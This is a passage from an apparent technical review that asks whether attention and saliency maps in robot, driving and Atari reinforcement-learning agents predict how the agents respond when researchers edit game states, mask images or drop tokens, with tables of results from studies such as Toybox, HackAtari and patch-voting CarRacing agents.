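Qiu and colleagues attributed the original model's failures to features that suit video prediction better than control. They retrained it with an extra objective, AGRA (action-grounded representation alignment), which aligns one layer of the video model with the features of DINOv2, an image encoder that separates objects from their surroundings more cleanly. On a real robot picking up familiar objects, success rose from 17 to 40 of 50 trials (34 to 80 per cent).

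Attention and masking both changed in the expected direction after the change in training. More of the attention weight fell inside the hand-object area, and the ratio rose under all four interventions, though only trivially for shuffling. This is the study's most direct sign that the two methods agree. But the result covers only the region as a whole, and Qiu and colleagues don't report how well the two maps match token by token.

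It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the change in focus. The ratio rose by about a fifth with average values, while success more than doubled. The new objective also changes the features, so the decoder might locate objects better even if it attended to the same places. If the features around the hand became more distinctive, they would also be further from the average, which would increase the ratio even if the decoder used them in the same way.

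In simulation, the gains were much smaller. With limited training data, success on familiar tasks rose from 58.4 to 61.8 per cent, and on new combinations of objects from 59.6 to 66.3 per cent. Qiu and colleagues explain that in plain simulated scenes the original robot often grasped the object and then let it slip, which better vision can't fix. That would fit their view that the real robot had been distracted by its surroundings. Changing only the background would test this directly, but of their 40 trials with altered appearances, 32 changed the plate and only eight changed the tablecloth.

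When they trained the decoder of another of their simulated robots while keeping the video model fixed, they found that it tended to ignore the images and rely on the robot's own joint positions. It still succeeded in 52.9 per cent of trials on familiar tasks. An attention map over the image can leave out this reliance on joint positions, and it would not look empty even though the decoder tended to ignore the images.

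### Bright sky in a driving model

*Discrete-WAM* suggests why its driving model attends to the sky, even though the sky is an unlikely source of information about where to steer. The sky may serve as an attention sink, a smooth and stable part of the image where a head can harmlessly put its weight when nothing else is useful. The model might also store general information about the scene in the sky tokens, as some vision transformers do with background patches.

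To test whether the sky affects driving, the researchers masked the top third of the front camera's image, which is roughly where the sky appears. They also masked everything except the top third.

| Front camera image | Average error of the planned path |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.770 m |
| Top third masked | 0.772 m |
| Only the top third visible | 0.780 m |

The sky is bright in the attention map, but masking it worsened the result by only two millimetres, so its brightness is a poor guide to its effect. The paper reaches the same conclusion and warns against treating attention to the sky as evidence that the sky influences driving.

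Hiding the lower part of the image, which contains the road, lane markings and most of the traffic, increased the error by one centimetre, or 1.3 per cent. This hardly supports the paper's further conclusion that the lower part is essential for accurate planning. The model also receives the car's own motion and a navigation command, which may be enough to predict an ordinary stretch of driving. If so, the test reveals little about the importance of either part of the image. An average over thousands of ordinary scenes could also obscure a few in which the lower part was vital, such as those with a car braking ahead.

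The test doesn't separate the two explanations for the bright sky either. Masking changes the pixels but leaves the tokens in place, so the model could still use them to store information from elsewhere. Attention shifts towards the road and vehicles when the top third is masked, but this only shows where the weight went. Cutting attention to the sky tokens while leaving the image unchanged would be more informative. If those tokens are only a sink, moving the weight to equally harmless tokens should barely change the planned path.

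Low attention can be just as misleading. In *LiLa-WAM* (2026), a robot model's visual tokens give little weight to its action tokens throughout movement generation. The paper blocks this link on ten simulated tasks and concludes that it is nevertheless important for predicting how the scene will change.

### Dropping the tokens that receive little attention

*Sparse-WAM* is a more practical test because it uses attention to decide which parts of a predicted future a robot can do without. While a robot model refines its future frames and action together, *Sparse-WAM* processes everything in the first step, then continues with only part of each future frame. It keeps the positions that receive the most attention in each frame and others that receive steady attention across all frames. It also compares this selection with a random one of the same size, a comparison that Zhang's shifts lack.

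| Robot model | Share of each future frame dropped | Success with nothing dropped | Chosen by attention | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano, on 120 varied tasks | 49% | 36.8% | 35.5% | 31.7% |
| FastWAM-Joint, on LIBERO | 43% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 96.3% |

Tokens selected by attention are more useful than tokens selected at random. The difference is barely detectable in the 1,200 trials with Cosmos but clear in the 2,000 trials on LIBERO. It is largest on LIBERO's longer tasks, where the success rate was 97.2 per cent with attention-based selection and 92.4 per cent with random selection.

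Still, the random selection did fairly well, so many of the future tokens must be redundant. The test also doesn't remove the dropped tokens completely. They take part in the first step, and the model then updates them using predictions saved from that step. All the tokens for the current camera images remain. The results suggest that the robot can mostly do without fresh calculations for the tokens that receive little attention. Dropping the most attended tokens instead would show whether the bright areas are needed, but *Sparse-WAM* doesn't include that test.

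The choice of attention weights seems to matter too. For Cosmos, *Sparse-WAM* ranks positions by the attention they receive in six layers, where attention is concentrated and falls largely on the relevant future frame. Success was 35.5 per cent with these six layers and 33.3 per cent when attention was averaged over all layers. That difference could be chance, but it is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that some heads are much better guides than others.

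The selection became less reliable when the scene changed. *Sparse-WAM* tested FastWAM-Joint on versions of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and other conditions. Dropping 43 per cent of each future frame barely changed average success (70.0 per cent instead of 70.9), but dropping 68 per cent reduced it to 63.0. With altered camera positions, success fell from 51 to 31 per cent. *Sparse-WAM* suggests that when the model keeps few tokens, small changes in the attention weights can push a relevant one below the cut-off. The paper has no comparison with random selection in these altered scenes, so the robot might also just need more of the future frame when the view is unfamiliar.

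## What did changing the game state show about saliency maps?

A mask or an edited hidden state can give a network something no real game would produce, so its response is hard to interpret. Atrey and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the game's state and having the game render the new frame. They tested three explanations that saliency maps had suggested, and the maps did not respond to the changes as predicted in any of the three cases.

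### Changing the pixels or changing the game

Atrey and colleagues describe an agent and its game as a chain of causes:

game state → pixels → network → action

Blurring the ball changes the pixels and tests whether the agent's output depends on seeing the ball. Moving the ball in the game state instead produces a new frame that still follows the game's drawing rules. This tests how the agent responds to a ball in another place, which we need to know to judge the explanation that the agent follows the ball.

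Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes of intervention according to what they change.

| Class | Pixels | Game state | Concepts of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for people to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Change | Moving the player's character to a new position |

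Whether an edit preserves the meaning of a scene depends on the claim being tested. Reflecting the bricks in Breakout preserves the meaning if the claim is that the wall has a gap, but not if the claim is that the gap is on the left.

Such edits are difficult in the original Atari games because their source code isn't public. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) therefore built *Toybox*, which contains rewritten versions of Breakout, Space Invaders and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. Researchers can pause a Toybox game, edit its state and resume play. The copies aren't exact, so Tosch and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three methods on both versions of each game. The agents' performance was broadly similar on the two versions of Breakout and of Amidar. The Space Invaders scores weren't comparable because Toybox includes only that game's first level.

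### How researchers had used saliency maps

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map and found the 46 claims in 11 of them.

| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with a further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Built-in attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

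A gradient map estimates how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output. Perturbation maps are made by blurring parts of the image, as Greydanus and colleagues did, and object maps are made by covering whole objects with the background colour.

Two of the three tests came from Annasamy and Sycara (2019). They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet beside a route it had learned, and the agent ignored it. They also inverted the formation of enemies in Space Invaders, and their agent kept shooting from the left even though this no longer worked. The third test came from Rupprecht and colleagues (2018), who suspected that a Seaquest agent hadn't learned to surface for oxygen. They watched it play more games and found that it usually died of suffocation.

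The nine claims about attention come from Mott and colleagues and from Nikulin and colleagues, and include those about trip wires and Breakout tunnels. Mott and colleagues' test with a pasted fish doesn't count because it didn't test any of the listed claims.

About 7 per cent of the 46 claims were tested. That figure partly reflects a single paper, in which Yang and colleagues (2018) made 17 of the claims and tested none of them. Testing was also uncommon when counted by paper, as only two of the 11 papers included a test of at least one claim.

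Some claims would be very hard to test. Atrey and colleagues give the example of a Seaquest agent that supposedly shot a diver because it mistook the diver for an enemy. It is unclear what observation could show that the agent had not made this mistake. Yang and colleagues similarly wrote that their agent in the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance" when its map moves from the cars to the mileage display.

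### Turning a map into a testable claim

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a template:

{concept X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

For Breakout, the reasoning is that the bricks are salient, so the agent must have learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it. Since a trained network no longer changes, a tunnel should be about equally salient wherever it is if the network has learned to recognise tunnels in general. Atrey and colleagues measure an object's saliency as the average over a box around it.

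The template includes behaviour, but this prediction is only about the map. When the prediction fails, either the explanation is wrong or the map doesn't reflect what the network has learned. Telling which would also require checking whether the agent's behaviour changes.

The case studies used agents trained with A2C, a method whose network produces both a policy and a value estimate. The networks were feed-forward, so they carried no memory from one step to the next, and none had an attention mechanism. Atrey and colleagues made gradient, perturbation and object saliency maps for each case.

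### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

In the original frame, the map was bright over a gap in the bricks, which seemed to support the popular idea that agents aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues first moved only the bricks sideways. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they then moved the paddle and ball to the far left as well, but the original pattern didn't reappear around the tunnel. It also didn't reappear when they reflected the bricks, ball and paddle together.

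The complete reflection is the strongest of these tests because it preserves the distances between the objects. Moving only the bricks changes how easily the ball can reach the gap, so even an agent that aims at tunnels might treat the new position differently.

The network has no built-in left-right symmetry, however, and may have learned about tunnels only where it usually makes them. The result is evidence against a general ability to recognise tunnels, but the agent could still have a habit tied to one side of the screen. Atrey and colleagues say only that the hypothesis doesn't hold for all possible tunnels. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes too far in citing their experiment as refuting the idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels.

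Tosch and colleagues had already tested the behaviour directly. For each brick, they removed the rest of its column, so that hitting that brick would complete a tunnel, and measured how long an agent took to hit it. The agent cleared one central column very quickly and some bricks to the left of it a little more slowly. The remaining bricks all took about the same time. They also noticed that agents sent the ball to predictable places however the bricks were arranged. This fits a habit better than deliberate aiming. However, they trained this agent with a different method, PPO, so it may not have played like the A2C agent.

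### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, the score display was often as salient as the player's character, possibly because the agent had memorised a route and used the score to track its position along it. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for up to 1,000 steps, averaging over 50 runs.

All four changes reduced the agent's reward to some extent, usually because it died early. But the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course. The table shows how strongly the changes in reward and saliency were correlated over time.

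| Change to the displayed score | Correlation, object maps | Correlation, perturbation maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| Replaced by a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Started at 3,000 and lowered by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.12 | −0.09 |

Atrey and colleagues write that the object-map correlations were insignificant for all but one of the changes, but in their appendix only the fixed score gives an insignificant result. The relationship is still weak, as even a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation. Some of the correlation may also come from how they handled deaths. After an agent died, they kept its reward at the last value and set its saliency to zero, which could make the two differences grow together.

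The map correctly marked the score as important, since changing the score made the agent play worse. But the map didn't show how much harm a given change would do. This may be because an object map measures the effect of covering the score, and covering a misleading score may have much the same effect as covering a correct one.

The map also didn't show what the agent used the score for. The agent may use it to keep its place in a memorised route, which would explain the losses, but unfamiliar numbers might have disturbed the network in some other way. A more specific test would display a score from later in the usual route and check whether the agent makes the moves it usually makes at that point.

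### Moving enemies in Amidar

Enemies in Amidar seemed more salient when they were near the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues first measured each enemy's distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer and farther away and measured saliency again. In the table, a negative correlation means nearer enemies were more salient.

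| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Perturbation maps, ordinary play | Perturbation maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| 4 | −0.28 | −0.03 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −0.06 | −0.22 | 0.03 |

The figure of −0.30 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.03, which would match the reported p-value of 0.35.

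Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency depends at best very weakly on an enemy's distance. They also report no correlation in perturbation maps, but in those maps all five enemies were somewhat more salient when near during ordinary play, so the observers' impression was partly right for them. When the researchers moved the enemies, the pattern largely disappeared and remained significant only for enemy 1. Something that usually accompanies closeness, such as the enemy's place in the maze, may have caused the pattern.

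The experiment could have missed small effects. Judging by the p-values, there were only about 100 to 160 measurements for each of enemies 2 to 5 after they were moved. With so few, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 to 0.2 would not be statistically significant.

Amidar's design suggests another explanation. Tosch and colleagues observed that its enemies follow fixed loops, probably stored as a list of positions, so an enemy that a researcher moves jumps to the next position on the list. An agent can learn when each enemy will pass without judging distances. Tosch and colleagues tested this by giving the enemies new movement rules, such as turning at random or chasing the player. When the enemies started close by, the agent did surprisingly well, but only because it used a button that lets the player jump over them. Without jumping, it died quickly under every new rule.

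They suggest that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. If this was also true of the agent that Atrey and colleagues tested, then a map that didn't respond to distance was accurate, and the experiment would be evidence against the observers' explanation rather than the map.

### Later tests of saliency maps

Saliency maps have remained popular. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works that use them, 15 of which are based on attention, and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for an analysis of the use of saliency maps.

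In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) object that Atrey and colleagues relied on inspecting maps by eye. They instead ran automatic checks of five saliency methods on deep Q-network agents in four games. Their criticism is fair for the tunnel experiment, but less so for the Amidar experiments, where Atrey and colleagues compared measurements statistically.

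In one check, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones, layer by layer, starting with the output layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change a great deal. Maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' blur method changed little when the output layer was randomized, although this layer most directly influences the choice of action. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the method's score, which combines changes across all the actions. Scoring only the chosen action made the maps much more sensitive to the randomization. The Amidar perturbation maps also came from the blur method, so they might have the same weakness.

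The other check started with a completely hidden frame and revealed the most salient pixels first. With a good map, the network's original output should return quickly. No method did well on every measure, and the results depended on how the researchers hid the frame. In Frostbite, when black pixels hid the frame, a method called SARFA scored 1.22, while revealing pixels in random order scored 0.16. When random noise hid it, SARFA scored 0.20, below random order's 0.40. Different settings improved SARFA's result with noise but largely removed its advantage with black pixels.

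In Pong, a saliency map can look sensible and still be misleading. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that their agents' maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. But the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation of 0.996. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing, the agents did no better than random play. The agents evidently relied on the opponent's paddle, probably to estimate the ball's height.

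Hiding the opponent is in effect a pixel intervention, so the unfamiliar picture may explain some of the collapse. Another variation keeps everything visible but stops the opponent from moving after it returns the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report that changing the opponent's behaviour in this game also lowers performance. The map correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but it couldn't show that the agents were using the paddle as a substitute for the ball. Blüml and colleagues argue that only changing the game can expose such a shortcut.

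Blüml and colleagues made more than 200 variations of Atari games by editing the games' memory. Many variations make a game easier, such as a version of Freeway in which the cars stop moving. People improved on 13 of the 15 games in the study, while the agents, each trained on a single game, did worse on most. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on ten of the 15. The researchers didn't check whether saliency maps could have predicted these failures, so we can't tell from the study how often the maps mislead. But the results show that a high score is weak evidence that an agent has learned the rule an observer has in mind.

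The most favourable results for saliency maps come from Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They add up the saliency on each kind of object and average it over 50 frames, rather than interpreting single frames. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60 per cent of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two methods based on Q-learning, but only about 20 per cent in agents trained with A2C and PPO.

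Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the agents, so the DQN agents weren't just sensitive to any change of colour. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

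This is good evidence that saliency totals can reveal what an agent depends on. The same group's two-ball Pong experiment also supports this, and in the newer version the agents kept their preference when the balls swapped colours. But neither test shows what rule an agent follows. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that adding up saliency by object can obscure relations such as distance and speed. The shortcut in Pong depends on such a relation, between the positions of two paddles.

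*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) says that researchers still lack objective ways to validate explanations. It proposes testing explanations against a ground truth, a version of the Atari console whose workings are completely known. This could help researchers trace how a game produces its pixels, but they would still have to find out what a trained agent does with them.

### Which conclusions apply to built-in attention?

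The survey covers attention maps directly, but the case studies bear on them only by argument.

Like a saliency map, an attention map doesn't identify the rule behind an action, because several rules can produce the same map of locations. In Mott and colleagues' agent, changing the digits of the score might alter the values passed to the memory without changing the attention weights on the score. The agent could then act differently even though the map stayed the same and correctly showed where it attended.

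The warning about location also applies to that agent's attention maps. Its heads can select by position as well as by content, so a head whose map is bright over a tunnel may always attend to that part of the screen. Moving the tunnel would help show whether the head is responding to the tunnel or to its position.

Neither the objection to blurred frames nor the measured correlations apply to agents with built-in attention. An attention weight might follow a moved enemy much better than a computed saliency map does, but that has to be tested on those agents.

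Such tests need a different procedure when the agent has a memory, as Mott and colleagues' does. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents because these agents can memorise. If a researcher reset the score every few steps, the agent's memory would contain a history that no real game produces, which alone could make it play worse. It would be safer to save the game and the agent's memory at one moment, make a single change, and compare the agent's next few actions with those of an unchanged copy. Even then, if the change moved an object, the memory would still hold its old position, so the agent might need a few frames to respond to the new one.

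## Do agents with built-in attention pass tests that change the game?

Atrey and colleagues edited games played by agents that had no attention mechanism. Direct evidence is more limited for agents that do have one, consisting mainly of one altered sequence from Seaquest and a handful of altered scenes from a driving game and a shooting game. Nearly all of these alterations changed the picture rather than the game itself.

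Whether an agent still plays well after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new colour for the grass beside a road, is a separate question from whether an interpretation of its attention map correctly predicts how it will respond to a change that should matter. An agent that replayed a memorised sequence of moves would keep its score if someone repainted the walls, whatever its map seemed to show. Good scores in an altered scene are therefore weak support for any particular explanation of a map.

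### An extra fish in Seaquest

Mott and colleagues wanted to know whether their agent's attention influences its actions or merely accompanies them. Enemies in Atari games tend to appear at regular times and in regular formations, so an agent could do well by reacting to familiar patterns. The researchers therefore pasted an extra fish into the frames of a Seaquest game. It entered from the left at the start of the episode, which never happens in training.

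The attention map brightened over the fish, and the submarine moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the picture, so the shot couldn't destroy it, and the submarine turned back and fired again. Mott and colleagues conclude that the agent uses its attention to respond to new situations instead of repeating fixed patterns.

The second shot is the most informative part, because a memorised routine might happen to include one shot to the left but seems unlikely to include a return to the same spot. Visual input can reach this agent's policy only through the attention step, so any effect the fish's pixels had on the action came through that step.

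This is weaker evidence about the map itself. The vision core can carry information about the fish to other locations before the attention step, so the agent may not have got that information from the bright spot over the fish. Blocking attention to that spot while the fish stayed in view would test this. The example also leaves open whether the agent shoots at fish or at anything that comes in from the side at a certain height. Pasting in a diver, which earns no points when shot, would help to distinguish these two rules.

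Mott and colleagues show one such sequence and don't report how often the agent responded this way. They also don't show how an agent without attention responds to the same fish, and such an agent might well shoot it too.

Itaya and colleagues pasted a false oxygen gauge into the same game, which came closer to testing why the agent acts as it does. If their submarine rises because the gauge is low, it should go down again when the gauge looks full, and it did so after two frames.

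### Altered scenes in CarRacing and Doom

Tang and colleagues tested their patch-voting agents in six altered scenes without retraining them. They chose changes that did not alter the task or hide anything important. In CarRacing, they randomly shifted the colours of the road and grass, put black bars down both sides of the screen, or added a red blob ahead of the car and to its right. In DoomTakeCover, they raised the walls, changed the floor's texture, or put a blue blob with text near the top of the screen.

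For comparison, they ran three driving agents without an attention bottleneck. The first was a world-model agent, whose controller reads a compressed code from a separate network trained to reconstruct frames. The second also had a world model and a controller, but an evolutionary method trained them together. The third learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The table gives the average score and standard deviation over 100 games.

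| CarRacing agent | Original | Changed colours | Side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch voting | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| World model, evolved with its controller | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |

Tang and colleagues attribute the first world-model agent's losses to how it learned its code. Because the code must contain enough to redraw a frame, it has to describe things that don't matter for driving, and when those change, the controller receives misleading numbers. The patch-voting agent's controller receives only ten positions, so a black bar can affect it only by changing which patches get the most votes. A plain bar looks much like the nearly blank patches that received almost no votes in ordinary games.

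The bottleneck seems to help with the colours and the bars, but not with the red blob. With the blob in view, the PPO agent kept 99 per cent of its score and the patch-voting agent kept 98 per cent, so an agent can evidently learn to ignore a blob without any attention mechanism. The standard deviations describe how much scores varied between games, not how much the results would vary if each agent were trained again.

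In Doom, the patch-voting agent's average score fell from 1,125 to 934 with higher walls, 1,120 with the new floor and 1,035 with the text. The world-model agent's average fell from 959 to between 218 and 243 in all three tests. Scores in this game vary so much that the patch-voting agent's drop with the text could be chance, but its drop with higher walls is probably real. Tang and colleagues noticed that some patches move to the wall when the player nears a corner. If the agent uses those patches, wall height was more relevant than assumed.

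None of these tests shows how the agent uses the selected patches. The designers thought the Doom agent dodged fireballs by sight, but a later study suggested that it may just move rhythmically from side to side. Either strategy would still work with a new floor. Telling them apart would require changing the fireballs, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not alter the objects of interest. They add that their changes suited attention-based methods, and that their agent might do as badly as others, or worse, if the important objects changed.

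### A fake lane, a cat and random noise

We learn more about the map from the failures that Tang and colleagues report than from the successes. When they drew a fake lane parallel to the real one, the selected patches moved to the fake lane, and the car crossed over and drove on it.

This example links a map to behaviour more closely than any of the six altered scenes. The designers had observed that the patches lie along the edge of the road and move to a bend before the car turns, which suggests that the car steers by them. When there were two roads, the car took the one the patches moved to. But this is a single example, and the designers interpreted it afterwards. A stronger test would draw fake lanes on either side of many tracks and use the patches in the first few frames to predict which lane the car will take.

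In another scene, an online video replaced the grass. The agent selected patches on a cat with a white belly, and the car stopped. The white fur may have resembled the white markings at bends, which usually attract the most votes. When random noise replaced the grass, the agent selected only noise and scored −58, not far above the −100 a car gets for sitting still for a whole game.

Here the maps are useful for diagnosis because they quickly show that the agent has selected the wrong things. But they can't be used to predict how well an agent will drive, since the agents trained from scratch on the noisy background also selected only noise and still drove moderately well.

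### Attention over expected rewards

Atrey and colleagues identified a few tests that followed up a claim about a saliency map, including two on Atari agents in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2018). That paper's agent has an attention mechanism but doesn't use it to select parts of the screen.

Convolutional layers first condense the whole screen into one list of 256 numbers. For every action, the network stores 20 keys, each paired with a fixed value between −25 and 25 that stands for a possible future reward. A softmax compares the condensed screen with the keys, and the estimate for the action is the weighted sum of the values:

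Q(action) = sum over keys of (weight of key × value of key)

If an action had only three keys, with values of −25, 0 and 25 and weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, its estimate would be −2.5 + 0 + 17.5 = 15. The attention map is a grid of actions against rewards. A dark cell marks a high weight, which means that the agent predicts that reward for that action. The mechanism doesn't block any part of the screen.

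Annasamy and Sycara turned the stored keys back into images to find out what the agent had learned. For Ms. Pac-Man, the images contained yellow blobs in many places, which they interpreted as remembered positions of the player. But the images were a weak clue, because actions chosen by comparing the current screen with them matched the agent's own at most 31 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent for random choices.

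When the agent ignored the extra pellet, its attention stayed concentrated on a few expected rewards, so the network probably hadn't registered the pellet. In Space Invaders, shooting from the far left had cleared a triangular formation in training, and the agent kept shooting from there after the triangle was turned upside down.

These experiments start from a rule the agent is suspected of following, then make a change that should produce a particular response if the agent does follow it. The Seaquest test did this less clearly. However, these experiments are a few handmade examples, and the suspicion came from reconstructed images. They are not evidence for or against attention maps drawn over the screen.

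### Editing Atari games through their memory

Newer tools make such tests much easier to run on the original games by using the console's memory, which holds a game's variables while it runs. *OCAtari* (2023) identifies which memory cells hold properties such as an object's position and colour. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) uses this information to change a game by overwriting the cells as it runs. In Freeway, for example, cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and writing the same number into all of them makes the cars drive in line.

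An edit can also fail without any warning. Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle in both cell 21 and cell 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game overwrites it at the next step. Anyone who edits a game this way has to check that the change lasted.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the original games and tested them on the variations. They also trained new agents on the variations, which shows whether the changed game can be learned.

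| Variation | Original game | Variation, without retraining | Variation, trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes after returning the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows that in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, new agents learned the variation about as well as the original game or better. The first agents' scores therefore dropped because of what they had learned, not because the game had become too hard. In Kangaroo, agents earn most of their points by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys removes those points, and the agent trained without monkeys also scored zero. The drop in Kangaroo is therefore weak evidence of whether the original agent relied on a shortcut.

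Blüml and colleagues have since added subtler edits, including one that moves the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one or three pixels, a change people often don't notice. Edits this small would work well for testing attention maps, because a researcher could check whether the bright regions move with the shields.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The clearest case of an explanation leading to a successful test involves the Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues found this shortcut with an agent that computes named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and picks its action with a decision tree. In one position they examined, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

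The ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable guide to the ball's height than the ball itself.

The tree thus implied that an agent following this rule should fail if the opponent becomes invisible or stops following the ball. The decision-tree agents failed as predicted, and so did the conventional deep agents.

Agents need not rely entirely on the opponent. In the *HackAtari* results, PPO agents facing the frozen opponent averaged −12.6, while random play averaged −20.1, so the PPO agents must still have won some points. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the decision-tree agent's inputs and retrained it, it could play both the normal game and the one with an invisible opponent, by hitting steep shots that the opponent had trouble reaching.

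Either strategy could produce an attention map that is bright over the ball and both paddles. Mott and colleagues' agent reached 118 per cent of the human score in Pong, but they didn't test it against a frozen opponent, so we don't know whether it had learned the same shortcut.

### Agents that receive only the objects

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) find the objects in each frame and black out everything else before the network receives it. They compare this to hard attention, although the agent doesn't learn what to select because programmers fix the rule in advance.

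They trained PPO agents on several versions of this input and tested them in Pong, where the best possible score is 21. For comparison, they trained agents on ordinary greyscale frames and on a plain list of each object's properties.

| What the agent receives | Normal game | Opponent freezes | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grey frames | 21.0 | −4.4 | Not reported |
| Objects with their normal appearance | 21.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
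| Objects as white boxes | 21.0 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 21.0 | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| A separate image for each type of object | 21.0 | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of object properties | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

Removing the background greatly reduced the agents' dependence on the opponent's paddle, even though it was still visible. Blüml and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks favour relations between nearby objects, and the ball is the object that touches the agent's paddle. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents trained on ordinary frames use the same kind of network.

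Three of the masked agents did much worse against a frozen opponent than against a hidden one. If they had ignored the opponent's paddle, freezing it should have made little difference. Perhaps they used the paddle when they could see it, so freezing it misled them. A frozen opponent may also return the ball from unusual places, creating unfamiliar shots. There were only three training runs per design, and scores for the white boxes ranged from −2 to 20, so some runs may have learned a better strategy than others.

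The most useful comparison for interpreting maps is between agents that see objects with their normal appearance and agents that see them as white boxes. A map of what the agent receives would mark the same three moving objects in both designs, yet one agent scored 20 against the frozen opponent and the other 11. The agents can't use any visual information outside what the map marks, but the map doesn't predict how they respond when two of the objects no longer move together.

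A masked agent can also depend on something the mask removes. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a winding river, which the masks hide. Agents that received only objects still scored about 7,900, as high as agents that received ordinary frames. When the researchers straightened the river, the masked agents fell to about 2,900, while those with ordinary frames fell only to about 6,700. The masked agents had apparently learned the river's usual course during training, so they depended on it even though no map of their input would show it.

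The masks protected agents well against purely visual changes, such as new colours. They helped much less when the rules of movement changed, for example when the cars in Freeway behaved differently.

### What nobody has tested yet

None of this work compares a learned attention map with an agent's behaviour after a change to the game state. Mott and colleagues changed only pixels, and Tang and colleagues changed how the scene looked. The *HackAtari* experiments and the later study by Blüml and colleagues changed the games, but the agents they tested have no learned attention over the screen, and the object masks are fixed in advance.

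Beylier and colleagues come closest to testing this, with recoloured bricks and two-ball Pong, but they applied a saliency method to ordinary networks rather than using attention built into the agent. They tested ten agents for each learning method and repeated the colour test after every million training steps, which is far more systematic than examining a few selected frames. Their design would transfer easily to agents with built-in attention.

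In their third experiment, Beylier and colleagues trained a simulated human arm to press coloured buttons. Saliency on the buttons was lower for arms trained with buttons in fixed places than for arms trained with moving ones. Beylier and colleagues suspect that the first group had learned to use the position of its joints to work out where to reach. Comparing two separately trained groups doesn't test this directly. A direct test would be to move the buttons for an arm trained with fixed ones and see whether it pressed the places where they used to be.

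### A worked test: the trip wire in Space Invaders

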